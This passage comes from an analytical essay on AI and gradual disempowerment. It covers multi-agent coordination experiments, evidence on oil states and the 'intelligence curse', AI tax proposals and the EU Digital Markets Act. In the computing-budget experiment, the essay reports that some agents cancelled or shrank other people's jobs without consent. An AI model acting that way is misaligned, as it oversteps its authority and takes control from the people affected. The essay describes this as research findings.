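Two other studies give reasons to doubt that a firm's advantages will always help it. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. However, they tested four small OpenAI models bargaining over a house, each against a copy of itself, so stronger models never faced weaker ones. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that correctly worked out what the other side wanted tended to offer it without getting much in return. Firms often have more information than their customers, but they could not count on such agents to exploit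 what they know about customers. Better training might change that.

These experiments give moderate support to Kulveit's fourth step. A stronger AI usually gets better terms when it negotiates with a weaker one, but the provider, the role and how much each side loses by waiting can matter as much or more. None of the experiments tested the much larger differences in capability that concern Kulveit most.

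One proposed remedy is to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions this idea but does not expect an easy solution. Certification would suit a market with many traders better than an insurance dispute, where the customer cannot choose an opponent with a weaker AI. The paper also argues that personal agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now have over their users. If so, people might gain from having agents even if they lose some negotiations to stronger ones.

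### Do separate agents coordinate badly?

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several people shared something that could not satisfy them all. It compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could message one another. The coordinator did better in all four types of task, as these results for two newer Claude models show.

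| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of the changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
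| Group meal or trip | One person's specific request honoured | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs to run overnight than the budget could cover. In one scenario, Nadia needed her results for a decision on Monday, while Rosa said hers could wait until Friday. The agents knew the budget and could ask each other about priorities, yet the teams achieved less than half as much as their coordinators. Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in both arrangements, but its teams still achieved less than its coordinators.

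Much of the problem was inaction. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often overstepped instead, cancelling or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but the score measures what the group produced, which is closer to welfare than to agency. A researcher whose job was cancelled this way lost control of it even when the group gained.

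The clinic had no free appointments, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving someone with a routine visit. In one scenario, a man taking the blood thinner warfarin calls only to postpone a test. His daughter, speaking to a different agent about her inhaler, mentions that he has just started an antibiotic, which makes the test urgent. When the researchers split the facts across calls like this, separate agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases and the coordinator in 93%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%.

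However, sharing information was not always enough. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed when the facts were scattered, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning, but the patient still had no timely appointment. Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they had only the shared notes and calendar, compared with 70% when they could also message each other. Messaging sometimes hindered coordination, although Krier expects easy communication to let people act together.

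*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of work on personal assistants that affect third parties, describes similar problems. Group itineraries left out people's preferences, and scheduling agents committed to plans before checking that everyone could come.

The clinic results probably exaggerate the benefit of a coordinator, because Paliskara and colleagues selected scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle well. Unlike the representatives Kulveit has in mind, the clinic's agents also had little reason to compete, because their instructions described them as booking desks at the same clinic with the same standing procedures.

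### Leaders, rules and enforcement

To help the separate agents with the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Both kinds of lead improved the results at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving 4 or 8 people outperformed the single coordinator. The comparison was uneven, though, because every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told at the end of its instructions to do its best for everyone. Some of the improvement may have come from a clearer goal.

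At the clinic, better procedures improved results without a coordinator. The most effective set required agents to look for a same-day appointment before offering an alternative, to act on news about a patient even when it came from a relative, and to book before doing anything else. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the rates with coordinators. But the researchers did not give the coordinators the same procedures, which might have improved their results too.

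The software queue shows that a leader can make matters worse. Four developers each wanted a change in the next release, but there wasn't time to test them all. In the hardest scenario, separate Opus 5 agents achieved 65% of the best possible result. Adding a leader without guidance reduced this to 38%. With no leader, telling the agents the release manager's order of priority raised the result to 97%. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% with the order alone, but 95% when they also had a rule that the last change in line must drop out. These remedies had only about five runs each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

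For group meals and trips, written rules helped much less. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, was happy with two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues could have proper meals. When the agents had house rules, including one against changing another person's order without permission, Opus 5 teams honoured the key request in 58% of runs, up from 44% but still far below the coordinator's 88%. Even with the rules, some agent made a change that went against the request in 73% of runs.

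Enforcement by the software worked better. The researchers repeated runs in which Opus 5 teams had failed, this time blocking the final order until the agent placing it had read its messages. The teams then succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the researchers repeated the runs unchanged. Letting only a designated lead place the order barely helped, with a 47% success rate. Hobbes thought promises needed force behind them, and these agents did behave better when they could not break the rule, though the ordering software enforced it rather than a ruler.

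### How far a coordinator resembles a state

These remedies partly support Kulveit, because people's agents lost a great deal by acting separately and something outside the agents had to correct this. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed set of technical rules for agents that serve different people, identifies the underlying problem, which is that nobody has the authority to decide when two people's agents disagree. A state could supply that authority, but so could an employer, a union or the company that runs the software. Even where shared rules made a lead unnecessary, someone had to write them, and in the software queue a release manager had already decided whose work mattered most. Citizens who disagree about priorities would first need a way to settle them.

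The agents in *Worse Together* mostly failed by doing nothing, overlooking messages or acting too soon, in scenarios that left room for useful compromises. These failures also differed from the collective action problem in Kulveit's fifth step, in which each tenant's agent has a reason to accept the landlord's discount. More capable agents might avoid those mistakes and still accept the discount.

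The coordinators also had no interests of their own, whereas states do, as Kulveit says in the first step. The team lead had no jobs to run, no income to protect and no reason to stay in charge. A closer test would give the lead some jobs of its own and see whether it still divided the budget fairly.

The people in the computing task could not appeal the lead's decisions or replace it. In some versions, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to follow the lead's allocation and not to reopen the argument unless they had new facts. Adding this instruction, together with one about releasing unspent budget, changed the average score by less than one percentage point. Restricting objections therefore seems to have done little to make the lead more effective, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a coordinator that people can challenge. However, even without the added instruction,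 the agents either had been told to accept the lead's decisions or had no power to override them, so the experiment does not show how well a lead would work if people could overturn its decisions.

None of the experiments included a government, or a firm trying to gain power over citizens. The closest was the merchant in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, which bargained with one customer at a time and could not lobby for different rules. To test Kulveit's fifth step directly, researchers would need to set a company's agents, all with the same goal, against the agents of many separate customers. They could then add a regulator that both sides could try to influence. Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on whether a powerful protector stays loyal comes from how actual states behave.

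## Oil states and governments that do not need their citizens

Kulveit's proposal needs a state that takes its citizens' side, but it is not obvious why a state would once AI does most of the work. In its chapter on states, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of their position paper, suggests that a government's implicit alignment with its people, which comes from needing them, may matter more than elections.

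Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states conceded rights because they needed taxes and soldiers. A king who wanted to fight a war had to get money and men from subjects who could hide their grain, desert or revolt. Bargaining was often cheaper than force, and subjects could ask for representation in return. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments expanded schooling and political rights because they needed an educated workforce and a motivated army. They think similar needs helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations.

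But a government can need its people without giving them rights. The Soviet Union relied heavily on its citizens' labour and military service but allowed them little say. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy. A government's dependence on its citizens gives them something to bargain with, though they may still bargain badly or lose.

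### Taxes, force and law

Kulveit and colleagues consider how AI would affect three things that citizens now contribute to the state. The simplest is tax revenue. If AI produces most of a country's output, the government will collect most of its money from AI profits and have less financial reason to pay for the clinics and schools that keep workers healthy and skilled.

Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who come from the population and might refuse to act against it, and AI could replace them.

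The legal system also depends on people, since legislators write laws, judges interpret them, and officials use their judgement in applying them. AI could come to do much of this work, and the law might then grow so complex that people could not understand it without an AI of their own. Joani Reisen was able to appeal against her insurer because the rules on external review were simple enough to use. A good personal AI representative could help people with harder rules, but they would then depend on its supplier for access to the law.

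A government could make these changes without hostility to its citizens. It might automate to keep up with rival countries, save money, or reduce bribery. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

The tax argument is the easiest to put into numbers. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions raise roughly half of all tax revenue, mostly from people's earnings. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average member's revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). The invented budget below starts from a similar pattern.

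| Annual revenue (illustrative) | Before AI does most work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes on people's purchases | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Taxes on company profits | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Other income | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Suppose the government could save $10 billion a year by neglecting schools and clinics, but this would eventually reduce people's wages and purchases by a fifth. Before the change, when taxes on wages and purchases bring in $75 billion, the government would lose $15 billion in tax and end up $5 billion worse off. After the change, when those taxes bring in only $25 billion, it would lose $5 billion and end up $5 billion better off. In this example, neglect would leave the government better off whenever those taxes bring in less than $50 billion.

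The government would also have more reason to please companies, which would make capture easier. A one-fifth fall in taxable profits would cost it $2 billion before the change and $12 billion afterwards, so it would listen more closely to an AI company that threatened to move abroad.

The example covers only money. It also keeps total revenue the same, whereas AI might make the government much richer. A richer government could easily afford good schools, but it would need a reason other than money to provide them.

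This loss of incentive is the core of the "intelligence curse" that Greenblatt hopes to mitigate. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring them money and affect their ability to keep power. AI removes most of the first reason. It is harder to judge whether the second survives, and the best available evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

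### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Oil can give a government a large income while requiring work from very few of its citizens. To test whether this harms democracy, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of the economy. He then checked whether oil reliance predicted the country's rating five years later, after allowing for its income, its previous rating, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD.

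Reliance on oil exports lowered a country's democracy rating. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. The harm was greater in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year would lower the rating by 0.93 points. If the average income were $8,000, the drop would be only 0.16. Exports of food and other crops, which employ more people and bring governments less money, did not lower the rating.

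Ross also tested possible explanations. When he allowed for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, income and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and military spending by 6%. Taxation therefore seems to explain part of the effect, but most of it remained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years, which fits poorly with the idea that taxation slowly builds accountable government.

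Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. When Ross accounted separately for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil fell by about 60%. When he used a method that removes lasting differences between countries, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a broader challenge using data from 1800 to 2006. They also controlled for lasting differences between countries, and found no evidence that oil held back democracy. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

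Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Data from most of the two centuries could show little about oil, because no country produced any before 1860 and only four produced more than $100 worth per person as late as 1949. Even then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced in the developing world. That changed when governments took over the companies' assets and renegotiated contracts. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

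Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, allowing oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980, and found that it became clearly negative. They also objected to comparing oil countries only with their own past, because those countries had become slightly more democratic since the 1970s while countries without oil had progressed much further.

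The estimated effect is fairly small and depends on the date chosen for the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person was associated with a drop over five years of 1 point on a 100-point democracy scale if the change is dated to 1980, and 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they combine dictatorships with democracies, where oil seems to have no effect on average. They also say they cannot prove that the nationalisations caused the change.

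Later research has mostly supported part of the original claim. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied by region and political institutions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reported strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive, including from studies that controlled for lasting differences between countries, but mixed evidence on whether it weakens existing democracies. In a study of 100 developing countries, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found signs of a resource curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that favoured democracy.

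Schmoll and Swenson say in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether the curse exists, though they accept that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that a huge oil discovery has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts.

On balance, the research suggests that oil money helps rulers who are already unaccountable to their citizens stay that way. The evidence that it makes elected governments less accountable is much weaker, though local studies give some cause for concern. Unexpected oil income, or similar payments from central government, kept elected local officials in office longer in several countries, including Brazil and the United States. In mineral-rich parts of India, higher mineral prices led to more victories for candidates with criminal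 records, according to the studies in Ross's review.

In an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, those whom the researcher prompted to think of local revenue as taxation monitored officials more closely, but those who thought of it as a windfall did not. If ordinary people stopped paying most of the taxes, governments might have less reason to listen to them, and people might also watch their governments less closely.

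### Norway, Congo and Oman

The share of revenue from resources does not by itself determine how a government treats its people. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has one of the highest standards of living in the world and a national oil fund worth more than $300,000 per person. In Congo, an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

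Norway had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, long before it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, also points to its capable and largely honest civil service, its courts, and news media that examined how the system worked. Congo had a long history of war and authoritarian rule. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the intelligence curse and warn that few countries could copy Norway quickly.

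This comparison is mildly encouraging for countries that are already democracies when AI replaces most work. But about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the country needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, businesses and ministries. Norway's example therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but not that it would survive if its government hardly needed anyone.

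Dictatorships with similar oil wealth can also treat people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and neither changed rulers in that time. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

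*The Intelligence Curse* draws on the work of the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think the threat of revolt explains much of the difference. Rulers who fear an uprising have a reason to spend on the population, even if they do not need its taxes. Omanis' welfare improved enormously, but the sultan still decided how much to give them. Drago and Laine doubt such generosity will last, since a ruler can return to repression when the threat passes. They also expect AI to make revolts easier to prevent.

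### How closely AI profits resemble oil

In some ways AI would be a harder test than oil. A country can run out of oil, which gives even a dictator some reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI would not give him that reason, because it will not run out. A government with oil still needs officials and soldiers, but AI might replace them too.

In other ways the comparison is less alarming than Drago and Laine suggest. They expect governments to rely on corporate taxes from AI companies, but Ross counted corporate and income taxes together, and found that governments that relied on them tended to be more democratic. His results therefore do not show what happens when a government replaces taxes on wages with taxes on profits. A government that taxes AI companies, unlike one that sells its own oil, also has to deal with private owners who can organise and ask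 for something in return. The bargaining Tilly described might continue, but with a few companies instead of the public.

Andersen and Ross found that oil began to obstruct democracy after governments had taken control of most of the profits. If AI companies keep most of their profits, the better comparison may be the period before the 1970s, when oil did no clear harm to democracy. That is limited comfort, because governments then still needed their people for almost everything else, and the oil companies had considerable power over the countries where they worked. A government that took over the AI companies, or owned the AI systems itself, would be closer to a modern oil state.

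### Income without influence

Taxing AI and sharing the money would support people who can no longer earn a living, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make them depend more heavily on the state. Workers have some leverage over the government because they pay taxes. If the government paid their living expenses instead, it would gain leverage over them.

Alaska is a small example. Since 1982, the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, after falling oil prices left a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each person received about $1,000 instead of about $2,000. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend had to compete for money each year like other state spending, and that the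 governor could veto it.

Alaskans could still use their votes, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the dividend in full. But the following year the legislature approved far less than the traditional formula would have given. The dividend gave Alaskans income and a shared interest in how the state managed its oil money, but no right to the money that they could enforce against the state. To press their claims, they relied on courts and elections, which they would have had without the dividend.

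Most Alaskans could absorb the cut because the dividend supplemented their other income. People who lived entirely on such a payment would have no wages to fall back on while they fought a cut, and a government could threaten to reduce their payments further to discourage them. Savings or shares that people owned outright would be harder to take away, though a government could still tax them heavily.

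Raising the money is a separate difficulty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and AI companies commonly bill for. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so one business could sell a chatbot to another without paying it. It would also exempt small AI companies.

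The main attraction of the tax is that governments would collect it where people used the AI. A company can move its profits or data centres to a low-tax country more easily than it can move its customers. Greece or Argentina could therefore raise money from AI even if all the leading companies were American or Chinese.

The companies that rent out computing power would count the tokens and report them to the government. But auditors cannot yet reliably check the count without access to the AI's inner workings, which companies would want to keep secret. A firm that ran a freely available model on its own computers could avoid the tax. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did with its data protection law.

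A token tax could replace some of the revenue that governments lose as wages fall, but it would do less to replace their reasons for serving citizens. Because it is a tax on consumption, the government would collect less if people became too poor to buy AI services. But if a person living on government payments received $1,000 and spent $100 of it on AI, a 10% tax would return only $10 to the government, which gives it no financial reason to pay the $1,000. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to do so. That makes sense, but a later government can cut what an earlier one set up, as happened in Alaska.

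Irwin and colleagues also write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. This error makes poverty, rather than citizens' lack of influence, look like the main danger of a rentier state.

### Who would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that governments will have less reason to serve citizens whose work has no economic value. But he argues on economic and political grounds that a small group of people would stay in control if AI systems did what their owners wanted.

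His economic argument is that humans own the companies, land and machines, so the income from AI will go to humans even when nobody earns a wage. If AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole must become poor, but Davidson expects only a small fraction of humans to own the assets. Being able to tax AI income also does not give a government a reason to share the proceeds widely. Drago and Laine add that a country that did so might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

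Davidson's political argument is about the few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would see that they were losing control, and so small a group could probably agree on how to stop it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its owners want, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. These are rough notes after a couple of days' work, but the challenge is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues describe competitive pressure at length without showing that it would be strong enough to overcome the leaders' interest in keeping their positions.

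If Davidson is right, most people could still lose their influence, but the remedy would depend less on stopping humans from handing decisions to AI and more on making sure courts, legislatures and voters could still restrain the few people the AI obeyed.

Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is true early on, while governments still need workers and taxpayers. But in the invented budget, neglecting citizens becomes profitable halfway through the change, and by then people who waited for clear proof of harm might have much less bargaining power.

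Another reply is that votes do not depend on paying tax. A student, an unemployed person and a billionaire each have one vote, and retired people have considerable influence in many democracies although few of them work. A party that wanted to save money by neglecting schools would have to consider whether it would lose the next election, wherever the government's revenue came from. This answers any claim that citizens lose all influence when they stop paying tax, and it fits the evidence that oil has harmed established democracies less than the prospects of democracy elsewhere.

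The reply does not apply to dictatorships, where the effect of oil is clearest. Even in democracies, pensioners vote in countries that still depend on workers, and a government that tried to cancel elections would face strikes, lost revenue and officials who might not cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these deterrents. Elections would then depend more on courts, rival parties and politicians' willingness to accept defeat. A government with no financial reason to serve citizens can still have an electoral one, but only while losing an election removes it from office.

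## The European Union's Digital Markets Act

Elections give a government a reason to protect its citizens, but the government must also be able to make large companies obey. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) is the fullest attempt by a democratic authority to do so through general rules. It lists in advance what the largest technology companies must and must not do, so officials can act without first proving that a company is a monopoly. The main duties took effect in March 2024.

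The Act applies to gatekeepers, companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Apple is one because a developer who wants to reach iPhone owners can hardly avoid its App Store. The Act's official aims are fair treatment for businesses that depend on gatekeepers and markets in which rivals can challenge the gatekeepers. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), written for the European Commission's first review of the Act, also describes "user agency" as a central objective.

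### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates the gatekeepers and enforces the Act. To qualify, a company must normally have had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the past year. It must also run a type of service listed in the Act, such as a search engine, social network or operating system, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

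A company that reaches these thresholds can still argue that its service is not an important route to customers. By April 2026, companies had made that case for 15 services. The Commission accepted seven of the arguments outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. It did not designate Gmail, partly because email runs on open standards. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds, as it did with the iPad's operating system.

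At that point the seven gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft, which together had 23 designated services. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply. The Commission can then fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

Six of the seven are American groups and ByteDance is Chinese, although Booking.com is based in Amsterdam. Some gatekeepers and their trade associations suspect that the EU chose the thresholds to catch foreign companies. The Commission replies that the criteria are the same wherever a company is based, but it also expects the Act to help European start-ups grow and to reduce Europe's dependence on others. The EU could therefore protect citizens and help European business at the same time, and it had few giant platforms of its own to defend.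 A government might be slower to regulate companies that employed its voters and paid much of its tax.

### Help for users and help for rivals

Several of the duties give people something they can use directly.

| What gatekeepers must do | What a person can do as a result | Use by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for consent before combining personal data from different services | Refuse, and use a less personalised version | More than 45% refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% in some cases |
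| Let people take their data elsewhere | Download posts, searches or purchases, or send them to another service | Thousands of users and about 40 outside services |
| Connect their messaging services to others that ask | Message WhatsApp users from another app | Two new services |
| Allow other app stores | Install iPhone apps without using Apple's App Store | At least five stores, but little public data on users |

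The refusal rates suggest that many people want control over their data and will use it when a company has to ask. The Commission does not say which companies the figures describe, and the design of a consent screen strongly affects how people answer. The Commission sets no target for refusals because its aim is to give people a free choice.

Far fewer of the EU's roughly 450 million people have moved their data. Apple and Google are building a tool that would transfer messages, photos and passwords between iPhones and Android phones, which might make portability useful to people who have never heard of the Act. Fabric, a third-party service, already lets people gather their data and share it with AI agents. A personal AI representative would need such information to act well for its user.

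The messaging duty addresses a collective action problem. Someone who dislikes WhatsApp can delete it, but then loses touch with everyone who stays. Even if a group of friends would all prefer another app, each has a reason to wait for the others to move. If WhatsApp and the other app can exchange messages, one person can switch without losing touch with the rest. So far only two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, have connected to WhatsApp, both in November 2025. Meta does not have to support voice and video calls between apps until September 2027, so it is too early to judge the effect.

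Other duties mainly help businesses. Google may not favour its own services in search results, and Amazon may not use confidential data about the sellers on its marketplace to compete with them. Apple has to let other companies' watches and earbuds use more of the iPhone's features. Advertisers can find out what their advertisements cost and how well they perform. Customers may get better or cheaper products as a result, but they do not necessarily gain more influence.

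### From the law to an iPhone screen

The browser choice screen shows how much a duty's effect can depend on how companies carry it out. Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let people change default settings easily and to prompt them to choose a browser instead of defaulting to the gatekeeper's own.

Apple's browser choice screen first appeared in March 2024. People saw it when they opened Safari and could dismiss it by tapping "Not Now". The Commission opened an investigation that month because it suspected the design discouraged people from choosing. Apple then removed the "Not Now" button, made people go through the whole list, and put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. It also showed the new version to people who still had Safari as their default. The Commission closed the case in April 2025. The list is in random order and, according to Apple's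 *About the browser choice screen in the EU*, offered iPhone users in Austria 12 browsers in November 2025.

Google has used the choice screen more sparingly on Android. On phones other than Google's own Pixels, the screen appears only if the device is new or has been reset, and only if Chrome is the default browser. Chrome usually stays on the home screen even when the user picks another browser.

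In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) measured how the Act's choice screens affected use of Mozilla's Firefox browser. They compared daily use in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries between 2022 and 2025. They attribute the extra growth in the EU after March 2024 to the screens, assuming that Firefox use would have followed the same trend in both groups without the Act. From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple devices and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. The effect on Apple devices grew gradually from about 12% in the first month to 64% in the eleventh.

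Mozilla supplied the data, benefits from choice screens and employs two of the seven authors. However, Firefox use grew less on Android than on Apple devices, as one would expect if the screens caused the growth, because far fewer Android users saw one. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that the screens raised Firefox use by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw them.

Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. He estimates that the Act reduced Google's share of searches by less than 1% and Chrome's share of browsing by less than 2.5%. An earlier choice screen that the EU imposed on Microsoft reduced Internet Explorer's share by at most 2%. Vasquez Duque thinks most people either prefer the leading product or have little interest in trying another.

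These results are compatible because a small browser can double its use without taking much share from the others. If Firefox's share doubled from 2% to 4%, for example, all the other browsers together would lose only two percentage points. In addition, Vasquez Duque's draft dates from July 2025, so it could not cover most of the period in which Akesson and colleagues found the largest effects.

The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in *Firefox Benefits From Browser Choice Screens*, suggested that some of the new Firefox users were confused people wondering what had happened to Safari. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that someone picks Firefox on a choice screen every ten seconds, and people who choose it this way on an iPhone are five times as likely to keep it, according to OSnews. This is partial evidence against Gruber's suggestion, since confused users would probably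 not keep Firefox, though Mozilla has an interest in these figures.

Turkey achieved a larger shift away from Google without a choice screen. It banned Google from requiring or paying phone makers to make its search engine the exclusive default. Huawei then switched its phones to the Russian search engine Yandex, and about 10% of the market moved with it. But Huawei made that choice for its customers. A choice screen leaves the decision to the user, even if someone who reads a list of 12 browsers and keeps Safari does nothing for competition. That decision is small, though, and gives the user no say in how Apple runs the iPhone.

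### The fines and what followed

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, the first fines under the Act. Apple's case was about steering, which means telling customers about offers outside the App Store. Before March 2024, developers could not tell users in their apps that a subscription cost less on the developer's website. Apple then began to allow such messages, but the Commission found that Apple's conditions still prevented developers from making full use of them.

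Meta had asked people on Facebook and Instagram either to let it combine their data for personalised advertising or to pay for a version without advertisements. The Commission ruled that this did not give them the choice the Act required, because people who refused consent had no equivalent free service. Someone who could not afford the subscription had little power to refuse.

Meta appealed but changed its service. Since January 2026, it has offered a free version that uses less personal data and shows advertisements that are less personalised. This is a clear gain for users, though it came almost two years after the duty took effect. Apple also appealed and revised its terms, which the Commission was still assessing in April 2026.

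In July, the Commission also fined Alphabet €890 million for favouring its own search results and restricting developers on Google Play, its app store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The investigation had taken about 28 months. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so the fine was roughly a quarter of 1% of it, far below the 10% limit. A company might accept such a fine to keep a profitable practice. The fines matter more if they lead to changes like Meta's, and if the Commission is willing to impose larger ones on companies that do not change.

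The US government has pressed the EU to relax its technology rules. President Donald Trump has threatened tariffs over them, and in December 2025 his trade office named European companies, including Spotify and SAP, that could face fees or restrictions in return. The fine on Google risked further tension, according to Digital Journal's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026). The threats have not stopped enforcement, but outsiders cannot tell whether they explain the size of the fines or how long the cases took. The pressure shows that a company backed by a powerful government has another way to resist a regulator.

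### AI assistants and cloud services

The Act covers AI only in part. Its list of services includes virtual assistants, but by April 2026 no company had reported one that met the Act's thresholds, and the European Commission had designated none. Chatbots have no category of their own, though the Commission is considering whether some AI services already count as virtual assistants. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Act was "fit for purpose" and did not need amending, although many of those consulted wanted it to cover AI more fully.

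Gatekeepers' existing duties apply when they build AI into a designated service. Microsoft has let people reassign the keyboard button for its Copilot assistant so that it opens a competing assistant. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give other companies' AI the same access to Android features that its own Gemini has. A separate proceeding concerned the search data that Google must share with competitors, which may include chatbots that search the web.

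These duties could help an independent supplier of personal AI representatives, since an assistant that cannot read messages or open apps is of limited use. They do much less than the mandatory interoperability that Greenblatt proposes, because they can provide access to the phone an assistant runs on but not to the AI model behind it.

Cloud services, which rent computing power to other businesses, came under the Act much later. The Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure on 8 December 2026, according to its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Neither service had met the thresholds, partly because cloud providers sell mostly to companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission instead relied on their size, their long lead in the market and technical features that make it hard for customers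 to leave.

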